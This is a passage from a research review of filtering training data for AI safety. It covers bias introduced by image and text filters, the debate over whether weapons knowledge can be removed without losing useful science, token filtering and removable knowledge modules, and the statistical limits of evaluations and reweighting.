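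An independent audit helps explain why the filter removed so many images of people. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three detectors of sexual or otherwise inappropriate images, including a LAION detector that appears to be the one Stability AI used. The test images were harmless, so every flagged image was a false positive. With a cutoff of 0.7, the LAION detector flagged only one of 11,685 images without people. On a set of captioned web photos, it flagged 18.5% of the images of women and 0.66% of those of men. The gap was smaller on a second set of everyday photos, at 5.1% and 0.8%.

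The women in the flagged photos were mostly doing ordinary things such as eating or playing sport. Heat maps of the detector's decisions suggested that it responded mainly to faces, especially women's. In one photo, it focused on a woman's face even though the man beside her was showing much more skin. The web photos included 4,037 of women and 7,069 of men, so filtering them with this detector would lower the women's share from 36% to 32%. The much stricter cutoff of 0.1 would flag at least as many harmless images of each gender.

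The overall share of images removed can hide this sort of damage. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) used LAION's scores to filter a smaller collection, LAION-Pop, with a cutoff of 0.2, and kept over 90% of the images. If false positives are as uneven as Leu and colleagues found, a large part of what was removed could be harmless pictures of women.

Filtering one subject can also affect how a model draws related ones. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues found that models trained without most images of children were less likely to draw a playground when prompted with "playground", or a young woman when prompted with "woman" or "mother" (*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, 2025). A developer who counted only captions about children would miss these changes.

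### Imbalances from other steps

Developers of image models also filter for quality, which can shift the data at least as much as safety filtering can. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited a quality filter for DataComp, a public benchmark for building image datasets. The filter uses CLIP to score how well each image matches its text and keeps the highest-scoring 30%. The benchmark's makers had already removed images and text that they classed as sexual or toxic, so the audit measured only the quality filter's additional effect.

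Hong and colleagues used commercial face-recognition software to guess the gender of people in about 11,000 images that each contained a single face. Before the quality filter, there were 42.1% more images of men than of women. Afterwards, there were 63.9% more. The number of women per 100 men fell 13%, from 70 to 61. A second method of guessing gender showed a fall of about 10%. OpenAI's safety filters had lowered the ratio of "woman" to "man" in captions by 8.5%, though faces and caption words are not directly comparable.

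The quality filter was also more likely to remove images whose text mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people, although it wasn't trained to detect toxicity. It kept 48% of images with English text, compared with 30% of all images. Hong and colleagues note that some groups' images may come from websites with better descriptions, so the differences don't prove that CLIP treats otherwise identical images differently. The filtering still changes the mix of training data.

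This complicates the choice of a target distribution. If a developer calculates weights to correct for the safety filter and then applies a quality filter, the balance will shift again. Matching the data from before both filters would correct for both shifts, but it would also give more weight to the kinds of badly captioned images that the quality filter was meant to reduce.

Removing duplicates raises the same problem. OpenAI removed near-copies that made up nearly a quarter of its dataset, about five times as much data as its safety filters took out. People slightly preferred the images from the model trained without the duplicates, but OpenAI does not report caption word counts for this step. Slyman, Lee and colleagues later studied how removing duplicates affects social bias in models trained on images and captions (*FairDeDup*, 2024).

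*Haste Makes Waste?* notes that the makers of image models usually don't disclose details of their training data, so outsiders can rarely tell whether other developers have tried OpenAI's method. Later experiments such as *No Safe Dose* have compared models trained on different sets of images. A similar test of reweighting would need three models trained from scratch, one on the original data, one on the data left after filtering, and one on that filtered data with weights applied. It would also need prompts chosen in advance and published counts of what each model draws.

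## Whether useful knowledge can be kept when dangerous knowledge is removed

A developer who loosens a filter recovers harmless material but may also let more harmful material through. That risk may be too great for weapons knowledge, so the developer needs a way to remove the dangerous part of a science and keep the rest. Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, doubts that this can be done with acceptable tradeoffs.

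In a post on X, Wei wrote that Anthropic had considered filtering pretraining data for chemical and biological weapons and decided against relying on it. Wei granted that the idea is attractive, because nobody can extract knowledge that a model never had, even by stealing its weights. But removing only text directly about these weapons had "relatively small effects" on what the models could do in the two fields, and broader filtering gave mixed results. More research might have helped, Wei wrote, but an effective filter would probably have had to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. Wei wasn't sure the lower risk would be worth that loss. Anthropic instead relies on classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

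Dangerous and useful knowledge can overlap closely, as the materials O'Brien and colleagues used for their filter show. A sample question from WMDP-Bio, their test of weapons-related biology, asks which viral vector carries genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Someone developing a gene therapy needs to know that too. The team's blocklist of 6,178 terms includes "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics".

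Anthropic's published results are compatible with Wei's account. The filter that Chen and colleagues chose removed about a third of their model's lead over random guessing on weapons questions. That reduces risk, but the remaining two thirds is too much if the aim is a model that can't help with weapons. More aggressive filtering mainly hurt the model's performance in chemistry and biology. Wei judged that a filter strong enough to prevent such help would probably ruin a model for science, which goes further than these results show.

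Wei also expects filtering to become less useful as models do more of their own research with tools, since they can look up what they never learned. A very capable model might also work out missing facts. Both points have partial answers. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the information, a person could usually find it without the model, so the model adds little. Rathi and Radford point out that a model without the knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length, which gives a monitoring system much more text to check for problems.

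### O'Brien's reply

Kyle O'Brien, joint first author of the Deep Ignorance paper, replied to Wei in 2026, speaking only for himself. He welcomed the post but wanted more evidence before anyone changed their mind about filtering. Wei had given no figures, and O'Brien asked how much harmless knowledge from neighbouring subjects the models had lost, whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or several stages, and whether the tests were textbook questions or practical tasks designed by experts. He also asked whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

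O'Brien also asked what Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with. He reported that in his own project, replacing the flagged documents with extra general biology text "mitigates most of the degradations in benign knowledge". If so, a developer who filters without choosing the replacements carefully could blame the filter for an avoidable loss.

O'Brien also questioned whether every user needs the same model. A developer could train a model on filtered data and give more than 99% of users that version, which would lack the dangerous knowledge. Biologists who had registered in advance would get a version trained further on the removed documents.

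Outsiders can't check Wei's account against other companies' experience, because those companies publish so little. O'Brien and colleagues list several large developers that mention filtering, but none of those developers says precisely what it removed, how much, or how it tested the result. OpenAI did disclose that it reused GPT-4o's weapons filters on the data for its open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). So OpenAI has accepted some loss from filtering in at least two models, but nobody outside the company knows how large that loss was.

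### Replacement documents as weights

Replacing removed documents is a coarse form of reweighting, because it gives some kinds of document more influence on the model. For the weak filter in Deep Ignorance, the published figures are enough to estimate the weights.

In the last phase of training, the classifier removed 4.96% of the documents and cleared another 4.40% that the blocklist had flagged. The researchers filled the gap with more documents of the cleared kind. If they replaced the removed documents one for one, this kind then made up 9.36% of the data. Each cleared document therefore counted as

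9.36 / 4.40 ≈ 2.13

documents, and every other document counted as one. This is a post-stratification weight, where the cell is "flagged by the blocklist". If the replacements were repeats, Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of about 95% of the retained documents. If they were new documents, there was no loss of precision at all.

Chen and colleagues replaced the documents they removed with others from a larger filtered pool, which in effect gave every retained document the same weight. This may be one reason why their more aggressive filters damaged knowledge of biology and chemistry, but they didn't test other ways of replacing the data.

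A weight of 2.13 is only right if the cleared documents can stand in for the harmless documents that the classifier removed by mistake, and there is some reason to doubt that they can. Most of the removed documents were scientific papers, and the classifier usually agreed with the blocklist about those. It disagreed much more often about documents from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming material. The cleared documents therefore probably had a larger share of software questions, and less medicine, than the removed ones. Giving all the cleared documents the same weight may have restored the amount of technical writing better than the amount of biomedical knowledge.

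It could also miss losses unrelated to science. The classifier was trained only on English text, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this made it remove harmless translation exercises. Adding more English biology papers would not replace those exercises.

An appendix to their paper gives results for four combinations of filters, which the table shows next to those for the unfiltered model. Each WMDP-Bio score is the average across the benchmark's two versions. "Both" means the blocklist followed by the classifier.

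| First phase | Last phase | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 39.7% | 44.9% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 29.9% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist | Both | 30.4% | 44.8% |
| Both | Blocklist | 31.0% | 43.2% |
| Both | Both | 30.5% | 43.9% |

Using the classifier in the last phase raised the average MMLU score from 43.2% to 44.4% and left the average WMDP-Bio score at 30.4%. This is consistent with the replacements having restored harmless knowledge without bringing back dangerous knowledge.

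But with the classifier, the model both kept the cleared documents and got extra ones to fill the gap. The table includes no model with the classifier but without these targeted replacements, so it doesn't show how much they contributed. The gain may also be partly chance, since using the classifier in the first phase should have saved harmless text too, yet the average MMLU score was half a point lower with it than without it. MMLU as a whole is also a weak test of biology.

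O'Brien's claim about replacements is plausible, and the results don't contradict it. But it currently has the same weakness O'Brien found in Wei's claim, because it rests on a researcher's account of what happened rather than a published comparison.

### Removing words instead of documents

A more precise filter would leave less to replace. Suppose a 1,000-word biology article has 100 words about treating a disease, and a developer wants to remove medicine but keep biology. A document filter must either keep the 100 words or lose the other 900. Rathi and Radford avoid this choice by filtering individual tokens.

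GPT-2 gave them another reason to work at this scale. OpenAI had trained it on English documents, but some contained short French quotations, and researchers later found that the model had learned basic French. If a model can learn from fragments like these, a filter that judges whole documents will miss some dangerous material.

Rathi and Radford first had to decide which tokens were medical. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which people can describe in words. They found about 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered all of a phrase such as "insert the catheter" rather than just the last word.

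Running this tool on the whole training set would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a small classifier to imitate it. The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Its F1 score on web pages was 0.89.

They tried two ways of using the labels. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but gets no training in predicting them. If ℓₜ is the loss on token t, and mₜ is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others, the model minimises

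L = Σ mₜ ℓₜ / Σ mₜ

This is the weighted training formula applied to tokens instead of documents, with weights of only 0 or 1. Token removal also replaces every medical token with a placeholder. The model then can't learn from the medical words as context, but it has to train on sentences with missing words.

Rathi and Radford compared token and document filters by training models with 521 million parameters at many different thresholds, which removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They wanted the models to have high loss on medical papers and low loss on biology papers. At any given level of medical loss, the token filter raised loss on biology less than the document filter did. Even with the token filter, the most aggressive thresholds worsened the models' predictions on every subject.

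They also trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. For each filtered model, they worked out how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would need about a thirtieth of the compute to match the document-filtered model, and less than a seven-thousandth to match the model trained with token removal.

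These slowdowns can also be expressed as differences in model size. The researchers increased the amount of text in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. A slowdown of 30 times therefore corresponds to an unfiltered model about 5.5 times smaller (√30), with some 330 million parameters, and a slowdown of 7,000 times to one about 84 times smaller, with 22 million.

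The models trained on filtered data also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On the sort of health questions that people type into a search engine, a judging model rated the token-filtered models' answers at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. On multiple-choice questions, token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology and had no visible effect on other subjects.

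Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew. This is evidence against a general rule that filtering has only small effects, and it's encouraging for O'Brien's side. But it doesn't resolve the problem Wei raises, because Rathi and Radford removed a whole profession's knowledge and tested the models on related science. Wei's problem is within biology, where one fact can serve both a vaccine developer and someone building a weapon. Even a token filter, which can separate two sentences in the same article, can't keep a fact for one reader and remove it for another. Rathi and Radford themselves say that filtering with classifiers is hard to get right for information with both good and bad uses.

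The method also depends on good labels. When the researchers changed some labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate for a poor classifier, but then the model loses more of its other knowledge. The researchers also warn that the trend with model size could reverse, since a much larger model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

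### Knowledge in removable modules

A developer could instead leave the dangerous text in the training data and control where in the model the knowledge goes. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a general way to do this. After each training item, an ordinary model changes all its parameters slightly to reduce the loss. Gradient routing makes the size of each change depend on both the item and the parameter. In its simplest form, item x changes parameter θⱼ by

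Δθⱼ = −η mⱼ(x) ∂ℓ(x)/∂θⱼ

where η sets the size of the step and mⱼ(x) is a mask, usually 0 or 1. Filtering out x is the same as setting the mask to 0 for every parameter. Doubling the weight of x sets it to 2 for every parameter. Routing allows a virology paper to change some parameters and leave others alone.

Selective gradient masking, which Shilov and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this idea to language models. It reserves some of the model's parameters for a particular subject. When the model trains on text about that subject, the method updates only the reserved parameters, so the knowledge collects there. The developer can then delete those parameters. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the result as a "removable slice" of the model.

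A newer method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), provides several such slices in one model. It comes from the company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, and Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested it on real scientific text. They added small modules to each layer of the network, one for each sensitive subject. If h is the input to the layer's large general part, which they call the core, the output is

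E₀(h) + Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h)

where E₀ is the core, Eᵢ is the module for subject i, and mᵢ is 1 if that module is switched on and 0 if it isn't.

When the model trains on a batch of virology papers, it uses the core and the virology module together. The module always learns from the batch, but in the main experiment the core did so only half the time. This was a compromise, because a core that never learned from virology papers would contain less virology but would also miss what those papers contain about the rest of biology. When the model trains on general text, the core always learns. In a fifth of those batches, the model also uses a randomly chosen module, so that the core works equally well with and without it. After training, the developer deletes the modules that a given group of users shouldn't have.

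In the main experiment, the researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. They measured performance by the compute ratio, the fraction of a full training run that an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss as the model being tested. A ratio of 1 means the two models are equally good, and 0.5 means the tested model is only as good as the ordinary one was halfway through training.

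Deleting a module had about the same effect as filtering out its subject before training. Producing five models with different selections of subjects took five training runs with filtering, but only one with GRAM. In a smaller test on children's stories, where story topics stood in for sensitive subjects, the average ratio for topics the researchers kept was 0.95 with GRAM and 0.96 with filtering. For stories about deadlines, one of the topics they removed, it was 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering.

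Roland and colleagues also tried something close to O'Brien's proposal for two versions of a model. They first trained a model on filtered data, then added a small set of extra parameters for each subject and trained only those on the removed text. This worked about as well as GRAM when users needed one subject. When the researchers switched on all four subjects, this method performed worse, while GRAM held its performance. At this scale, a developer can filter a subject out for most users and still provide it to a few.

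GRAM had a larger advantage when the researchers hid the labels of half the training data. Filtering removes only the documents labelled as sensitive, so the filtered models still learned the sensitive subjects and reached a ratio of 0.85 on them. With GRAM, deleting the modules brought the ratio down to 0.60. The proposed explanation is that once a module has specialised in virology, unlabelled virology papers mostly change that module too. This could matter a great deal in practice, because every classifier misses some documents. But the researchers hid labels at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss documents unlike its examples. Roland and colleagues leave that case for future work.

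Finally, Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, those without a subject fell further behind the ordinary model on it, while their performance on general text stayed close. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. However, these gaps are between models of the same size, and they note that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. That absolute ability is what matters to someone who wants help with a weapon, rather than the gap between the model and a version with the module switched on.

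The results by size also provide little evidence about biology, because the paper reports them for the set-up that kept virology and removed the other three subjects. The general performance score combines web text, code and scientific papers, so a loss in immunology or microbiology would hardly affect it. If the core lost useful biology along with the virology, these experiments would probably not detect it.

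Roland and colleagues acknowledge the problem that worries Wei. They write that where a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, a clean separation may be impossible with any method. Anthropic repeats this caveat and adds that it hasn't used GRAM in any production model and may never do so. Modules can, however, change who loses the useful knowledge. A vetted vaccine laboratory could keep the virology module, but a microbiology student without special access would still get the reduced model.

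### An experiment to decide between Wei and O'Brien

Wei and O'Brien disagree about how much useful science a model loses for each reduction in its dangerous abilities. A developer could measure this by training models with filters of at least three widths, from one that removes only text about weapons to one that removes most of microbiology. For each filter, the developer would train one model with random retained documents replacing the removed text and another with harmless biology replacing it, to see how much the choice of replacement helps. An unfiltered model would provide the baseline, and repeated runs would show how much the scores vary by chance.

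The tests matter as much as the training. Experts would have to write practical tasks that measure how much a model can help with weapons, and models should attempt them with and without a search tool. Scientists in neighbouring fields, such as vaccine design, gene therapy and infectious disease, would choose the tests of useful knowledge before anyone saw the results.

Wei would be right if every filter that brought the dangerous abilities below an agreed limit also did serious damage in those fields, even with harmless biology as the replacement. O'Brien would be right if a fairly narrow filter reached the limit with little damage and the biology replacements prevented most of the loss seen with random ones. If the filters worked well only until the models could search the web, Wei's point about tools would stand, whatever the experiment showed about the loss of useful science.

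The cost would be manageable with models the size of those in Deep Ignorance. One full training run took O'Brien and colleagues about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and the computing contract for all their pretraining cost $476,000. Training six filtered models and one unfiltered model would take about 109,000 GPU-hours without repeats. But models of that size know too little advanced biology to settle the question. The experiment would need models of several sizes, with the largest good enough to be of real help to a scientist. O'Brien wrote that a shortage of compute had already delayed his groups' plans to study how filtering scales, so a large company is most likely to be able to run the experiment.

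Even then, two developers could reasonably make different choices from the same results. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can screen every question and answer, so filtering adds less protection and may not be worth the lost scientific knowledge. A developer that publishes its model's weights might accept a much larger loss, because anyone can run that model without screening.

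## Whether average scores miss shifts in small groups

Audits of filtered data and tests of filtered models seem to disagree. C4's blocklist removed pages in African American English almost seven times as often as pages in White-aligned English, yet models trained without weapons or virus data did about as well on general tests as models trained on unfiltered data. The results differ partly because a list of swear words and a list of virology terms catch different text. They also differ because audits measure how much text one group lost, while general tests average a model's performance across many tasks.

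Both results can therefore be true. By one count, African American English made up only about one page in 880 of C4 before the blocklist, so a model could lose the dialect entirely and still predict the average web page almost as well. But an audit can't show that the model got worse, because a model might learn the dialect nearly as well from the 58% of its pages that remained as from all of them.

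### What an average can hide

Suppose that 1% of the questions in a test concern one group or subject, and that filtering lowers the model's score on them by 20 percentage points. If nothing else changes, the overall score falls by

0.01 × 20 = 0.2 points

Chen and colleagues give an uncertainty of 0.4 points for each of their weapons scores, and the unsafe-image rates in *No Safe Dose* have a standard error of about 0.4 points too. If two models' scores each have a standard error of 0.4 points and the errors are independent, the gap between the scores has a standard error of √(0.4² + 0.4²), or 0.57 points, and must exceed about 1.1 points to be statistically significant. A group with 1% of the questions can't produce a gap that large, because even a fall from 100% to zero on those questions lowers the average by only 1 point.

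The true errors may be even larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical reported standard errors are 40 to 60% too small. A reported error of 0.4 points would then mean a true error of about 0.7 to 1 point.

Welbl and colleagues' toxicity experiment is a real example of a large change in a small group that barely affects the average. Only 0.6% of C4's pages had a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. The researchers' mildest filter raised the model's loss on these pages from 2.62 to 3.16, but on the least toxic pages only from 2.30 to 2.33. The increase of 0.54 on the most toxic pages adds only about 0.003 to the average loss over all pages. The researchers wanted the model to get worse at toxic text, but the same damage to an equally rare dialect would be just as hard to see in the average.

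*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question, which is more precise because the two models tend to get the same questions wrong. The standard error of the gap is about √(d/n), where d is the share of the n questions that exactly one model gets right, so the gain is larger when the models agree more often. With 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.45 points if d is 20% and 0.2 points if d is 4%. In either case, a drop of 0.2 points would still be easy to mistake for chance.

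Scoring the group separately is more effective, provided that the test has enough questions about it. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a standard calculation of how many questions are enough. The table uses it to give the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting the loss, assuming the model scored 50% before filtering and results are not compared question by question.

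| Loss on the group's questions | Questions needed about the group | Fall in the overall score if the group is 1% of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 90 | 0.2 points |
| 10 points | 385 | 0.1 points |
| 5 points | 1,560 | 0.05 points |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 0.02 points |

An average can also make a concentrated loss look widespread. Maiwald and colleagues compared their protein models with 31 laboratory experiments on mutations in viruses. In the largest model, filtering out viral proteins lowered the average correlation with the experiments by 0.124. The correlation fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. The six retrovirus experiments account for just over half of the fall in the average.

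### The best controlled test on images

*No Safe Dose* provides the best controlled evidence on filtering images. It trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image model, PRX, on seven datasets and kept everything else fixed. The full dataset had 7.94 million images, of which LlavaGuard, a safety classifier, had rated 96,000 (1.2%) as unsafe. One dataset left out all the unsafe images, two included extra copies of them to raise their share to 5% and 9.6%, and the remaining three were smaller.

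Each model then generated 10,000 images, 9,000 from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content and 1,000 from ordinary prompts. LlavaGuard evaluated the images. The table also gives two distances, for which lower is better, and CLIPScore, for which higher is better.

| Training images | Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe outputs | FID | CLIPScore | DINO distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 16.6% | 28.1 | 0.261 | 33.1 |
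| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 20.6% | 27.9 | 0.260 | 36.4 |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 25.5% | 28.0 | 0.261 | 37.3 |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 26.4% | 27.7 | 0.260 | 37.8 |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 21.5% | 26.3 | 0.260 | 34.0 |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 26.2% | 26.8 | 0.261 | 37.5 |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 23.5% | 26.5 | 0.256 | 71.1 |

Removing all the flagged images lowered the rate of unsafe outputs from 20.6% to 16.6%. The filtered model also had the lowest rate according to three other safety classifiers. Over five training runs of each model, including four added later, the rate averaged 17.7% with filtering and 21.8% without, almost the same gap. However, the filtered model's rate varied between 14.5% and 19.3% across runs, so comparing a single pair of models could have been misleading.

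The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6% of outputs were unsafe when the dataset held 8 million images and 26.2% when it held 1 million. If harmless subjects behave the same way, a group's share of the retained data is the right measure to track, and adding more data in the same proportions won't help a group that the filter has made rarer.

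A category's share of the removed images is a poor predictor of how much the removal lowers its rate of unsafe pictures. Weapons made up 37.5% of the removed images, but the rate of unsafe weapons pictures fell by only 0.8 percentage points. Nudity made up 27.9%, and its rate fell by 1.8 points.

Even the strictest filter, which removed every image that any of four classifiers flagged, left 13.6% of outputs unsafe. Replacing the filtered model's text encoder with one trained to ignore unsafe meanings lowered its rate of unsafe outputs from 16.6% to 9.6%. The researchers suspect that the image model can produce unsafe images by combining concepts it learned from safe ones.

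Because the other scores hardly changed, they also conclude that filtering did not measurably reduce quality. This rules out harm to a particular group only if the scores can detect such harm.

### What FID and CLIPScore measure

FID, or Fréchet inception distance, compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image classifier called Inception turns each image into a long list of numbers, its features. FID then summarises each set by the average of every feature (μ) and by how the features vary together (the covariance matrix Σ). *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) gives the formula:

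FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

With a single feature, this is just the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations.

Very different sets of images can share both summaries. Suppose half the images in one set have a feature value of −1 and half have +1. In another set, three quarters have 0, one eighth have −2 and one eighth have +2. Both sets have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the distance between them is zero. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) points out that a better image classifier doesn't solve this problem as long as the score uses only averages and covariances. FID also can't show whether generated images have become more or less varied, according to *What FID Hides* (2026).

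FID uses features that Inception learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites evidence that this can make FID misleading for human faces.

The FID scores of 27.9 and 28.1 compare each model's pictures with photographs from COCO, a public collection of captioned everyday scenes, so the two models' pictures can still differ greatly from each other. Each model also scored 4.6 against its own training images, but that comparison can't reveal a shift in the data, because a model that faithfully copied a skewed dataset would get an excellent score.

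The model trained on only 100,000 images shows how much FID can miss. Its FID on COCO captions was 26.5, slightly better than the 27.9 of the model trained on 80 times as many images. On the safety prompts, FID rose only from 40.3 to 44.0, but a distance based on a different vision model, DINO, roughly doubled. The researchers interpreted the doubling as a loss of variety. The DINO distance was slightly lower for the filtered model than for the unfiltered one, so it gave no evidence that filtering reduced variety.

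CLIPScore uses CLIP to score each picture separately on how well it matches its prompt. A hundred pictures of male chief executives could all match the prompt "a ceo" very well, and their average score would not show that women were missing.

None of the experiment's tests counted who appeared in the pictures. The main training images came from other image models, mostly FLUX and Midjourney, so their mix of people reflects what those models tend to produce. At least one of the four safety classifiers flagged about 16% of these synthetic images, but only 6% of 1.5 million real ones. The researchers also trained a model on real photographs, but only on a filtered set, so there is no model trained on unfiltered photographs to compare it with.

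A count of women and men might not have found much anyway, because this filter removed so few images. About 40,000 of the removed images were in the nudity and sexual categories. Even if all of them showed women, and women appeared in only a tenth of the original images, the filter would have removed about 5% of the images of women. The models and the images they generated are available for research, so someone could check this without training a new model.

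### Measures that could reveal a shift

Several other measures can detect changes that these scores miss, but each has gaps of its own.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Word and topic counts before and after filtering | Which named groups and subjects became rarer | Groups nobody listed, changes in how a subject appears, and any effect on the model |
| A classifier trained to tell original from retained data | Changes that nobody thought to look for | Which changes matter, and often their size |
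| Loss by dialect or field | Whether the model predicts one kind of text worse | Bias in what the model writes |
| Counts of outputs for fixed prompts | Whom or what the model portrays | Anything outside the chosen prompts, and the cause of a change |

Counting words takes the least work, as OpenAI's quick check of its captions showed. Topic counts can also help explain a change. Lucy and colleagues found that filters favoured some occupations over others because they favoured the topics people in those occupations write about.

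The classifier test works because no classifier can distinguish two samples from the same distribution better than chance. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) applies this principle to image collections. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) reports that classifiers could tell C4 from similar web text datasets with high accuracy, while people did much worse.

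Telling original from retained data is harder, because the retained data are part of the original. In the two-dialect example, dialect A's share falls from 10% to 7.4%. A classifier that sees only the dialect should guess "original" for A and "retained" for B. With equal numbers from each dataset, it would be right

½ × 10% + ½ × 92.6% = 51.3%

of the time. An accuracy this close to chance looks reassuring, although the dialect has lost a quarter of its share. The classifier may also pick up the loss of harmful items, which is what the developer wanted. To measure only the collateral shift, the developer would have to take the harmful items out of the original sample first.

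Measuring loss separately for each source of text can show how a shift in the data affects the model. *Paloma* (2023) is a benchmark that does this for many sources, including 100 Reddit communities. Some models lagged behind others by about the same amount in every community. Others, often trained only on Common Crawl, did unusually badly on particular sources, which suggests gaps in their training data. *Paloma* also shows that common words contribute much of the total loss because they occur so often. Even an average for a single dialect can therefore hide poor predictions of the rarer words that distinguish it.

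A breakdown by dialect depends on accurate labels, and many of the C4 pages labelled as African American English were something else. Text from known speakers would be a better test. A small difference in loss also doesn't guarantee that the model writes about two groups equally well, as Welbl and colleagues' proof about output filters shows. A developer therefore needs to look at the model's output too.

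Counting outputs measures a group's share directly but takes many samples. If women make up 20% of a model's pictures for a prompt, a count of 100 pictures has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and a count of 1,000 has a margin of about 2.5 points.

### When no difference is significant

A finding of "no significant difference" can rule out very little. *No Safe Dose* found no significant difference on 1,000 ordinary prompts, where the filtered model produced 12 unsafe pictures and the unfiltered model 9. But a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.6 percentage points lower for the filtered model to 1.2 points higher, so the filtered model's true rate could be lower than the unfiltered model's 0.9% or more than twice as high.

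Maiwald and colleagues' equivalence test on non-viral proteins is stronger evidence, but it covered only the average over 3,000 proteins. If filtering had raised the loss on 30 of those proteins by 0.5 nats each, the average would have risen by only 0.005 nats, well inside their margin of 0.02. A developer has to test each group against the margin to show that none got much worse.

Testing many groups can also flag shifts that did not happen. If filtering had affected none of 40 groups, an ordinary significance test on each at the 5% level would still produce two false alarms on average. *evalci* applies standard corrections for this to every comparison, not just the ones a researcher chooses to report. The corrections make real losses harder to detect, so each group needs more test items.

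### Scoring paired models by group and by field

Each published experiment covers only part of this question. Welbl and colleagues scored filtered and unfiltered models by gender, ethnicity and dialect, but their toxicity filter removed at least 15% of the pages. Rathi and Radford scored their models by academic field, but not by dialect or demographic group. A better test would train pairs of models, one on the original data and one on the retained data, with the same settings and amount of training, and score each model on both datasets.

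As in the experiment to decide between Wei and O'Brien, the developer should choose the tests and margins in advance and repeat the training runs. It would also help to remove half of one dialect's text on purpose and see whether the tests detect the loss. If they don't, finding no loss from the safety filter would be weak evidence that the filter caused none.

If scores for every group and field stayed within the margin, the uneven removal that audits find would matter little for models trained with that filter. If the overall average stayed within the margin but scores for some dialects or fields did not, the critics would be right about those groups, even though the average would be accurate.

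A first version of this test would take little work. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, so anyone could score them on African American English, or on medicine separately from law and philosophy. A small gap would be hard to interpret because each filter has only one training run, but chance would be an unlikely explanation for a large gap that appeared with several of the filters.

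## What weights cannot restore

If tests like these showed that a filter had damaged a model, the developer might try to repair the damage by reweighting the remaining data. Large models may not follow the new weights closely, but reweighting also has limits that don't depend on how a model trains. To see them, suppose that a model follows the weights perfectly.

### Exact weights change nothing

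Suppose that a filter removes every item whose score s(x) reaches a threshold t. The keep probability is therefore

k(x) = 1 if s(x) < t, and k(x) = 0 if s(x) ≥ t

Items with features x make up a share q(x) = p(x) k(x) / K of the retained data. For a retained item, k(x) is 1, so q(x) = p(x) / K, and the density ratio is

p(x) / q(x) = p(x) / [p(x) / K] = K

The exact weight is the same for every retained item. OpenAI's filters kept about 95% of its images, so each retained image had an exact weight of about 0.95, regardless of what it showed. Equal weights cancel out of the weighted loss, so training with them is the same as training without weights.

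Choosing only the harmless part of the original data as the target doesn't help recover the harmless items that the filter removed. Exact weights would be zero for any harmful item that the filter missed, but every harmless item it kept would still get the same weight.

Weights restored dialect A in the two-dialect example only because they were based on each dialect's average keep probability, not on each document's own keep probability of 0 or 1.

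Economists face the same problem when a fixed cutoff determines who receives a treatment, such as a law that applies only to firms with at least 15 employees. Imbens and Lemieux (2008), in *Regression discontinuity designs*, point out that no firm size then includes both treated and untreated firms, so comparing the two groups always requires some extrapolation. Economists limit the extrapolation by comparing firms just above the cutoff with firms just below it. Similarly, a retained image that scored just below a filter's threshold may substitute well for a removed image that scored just above it, but not for one that scored far above it.

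### Why OpenAI's classifier had to be weak

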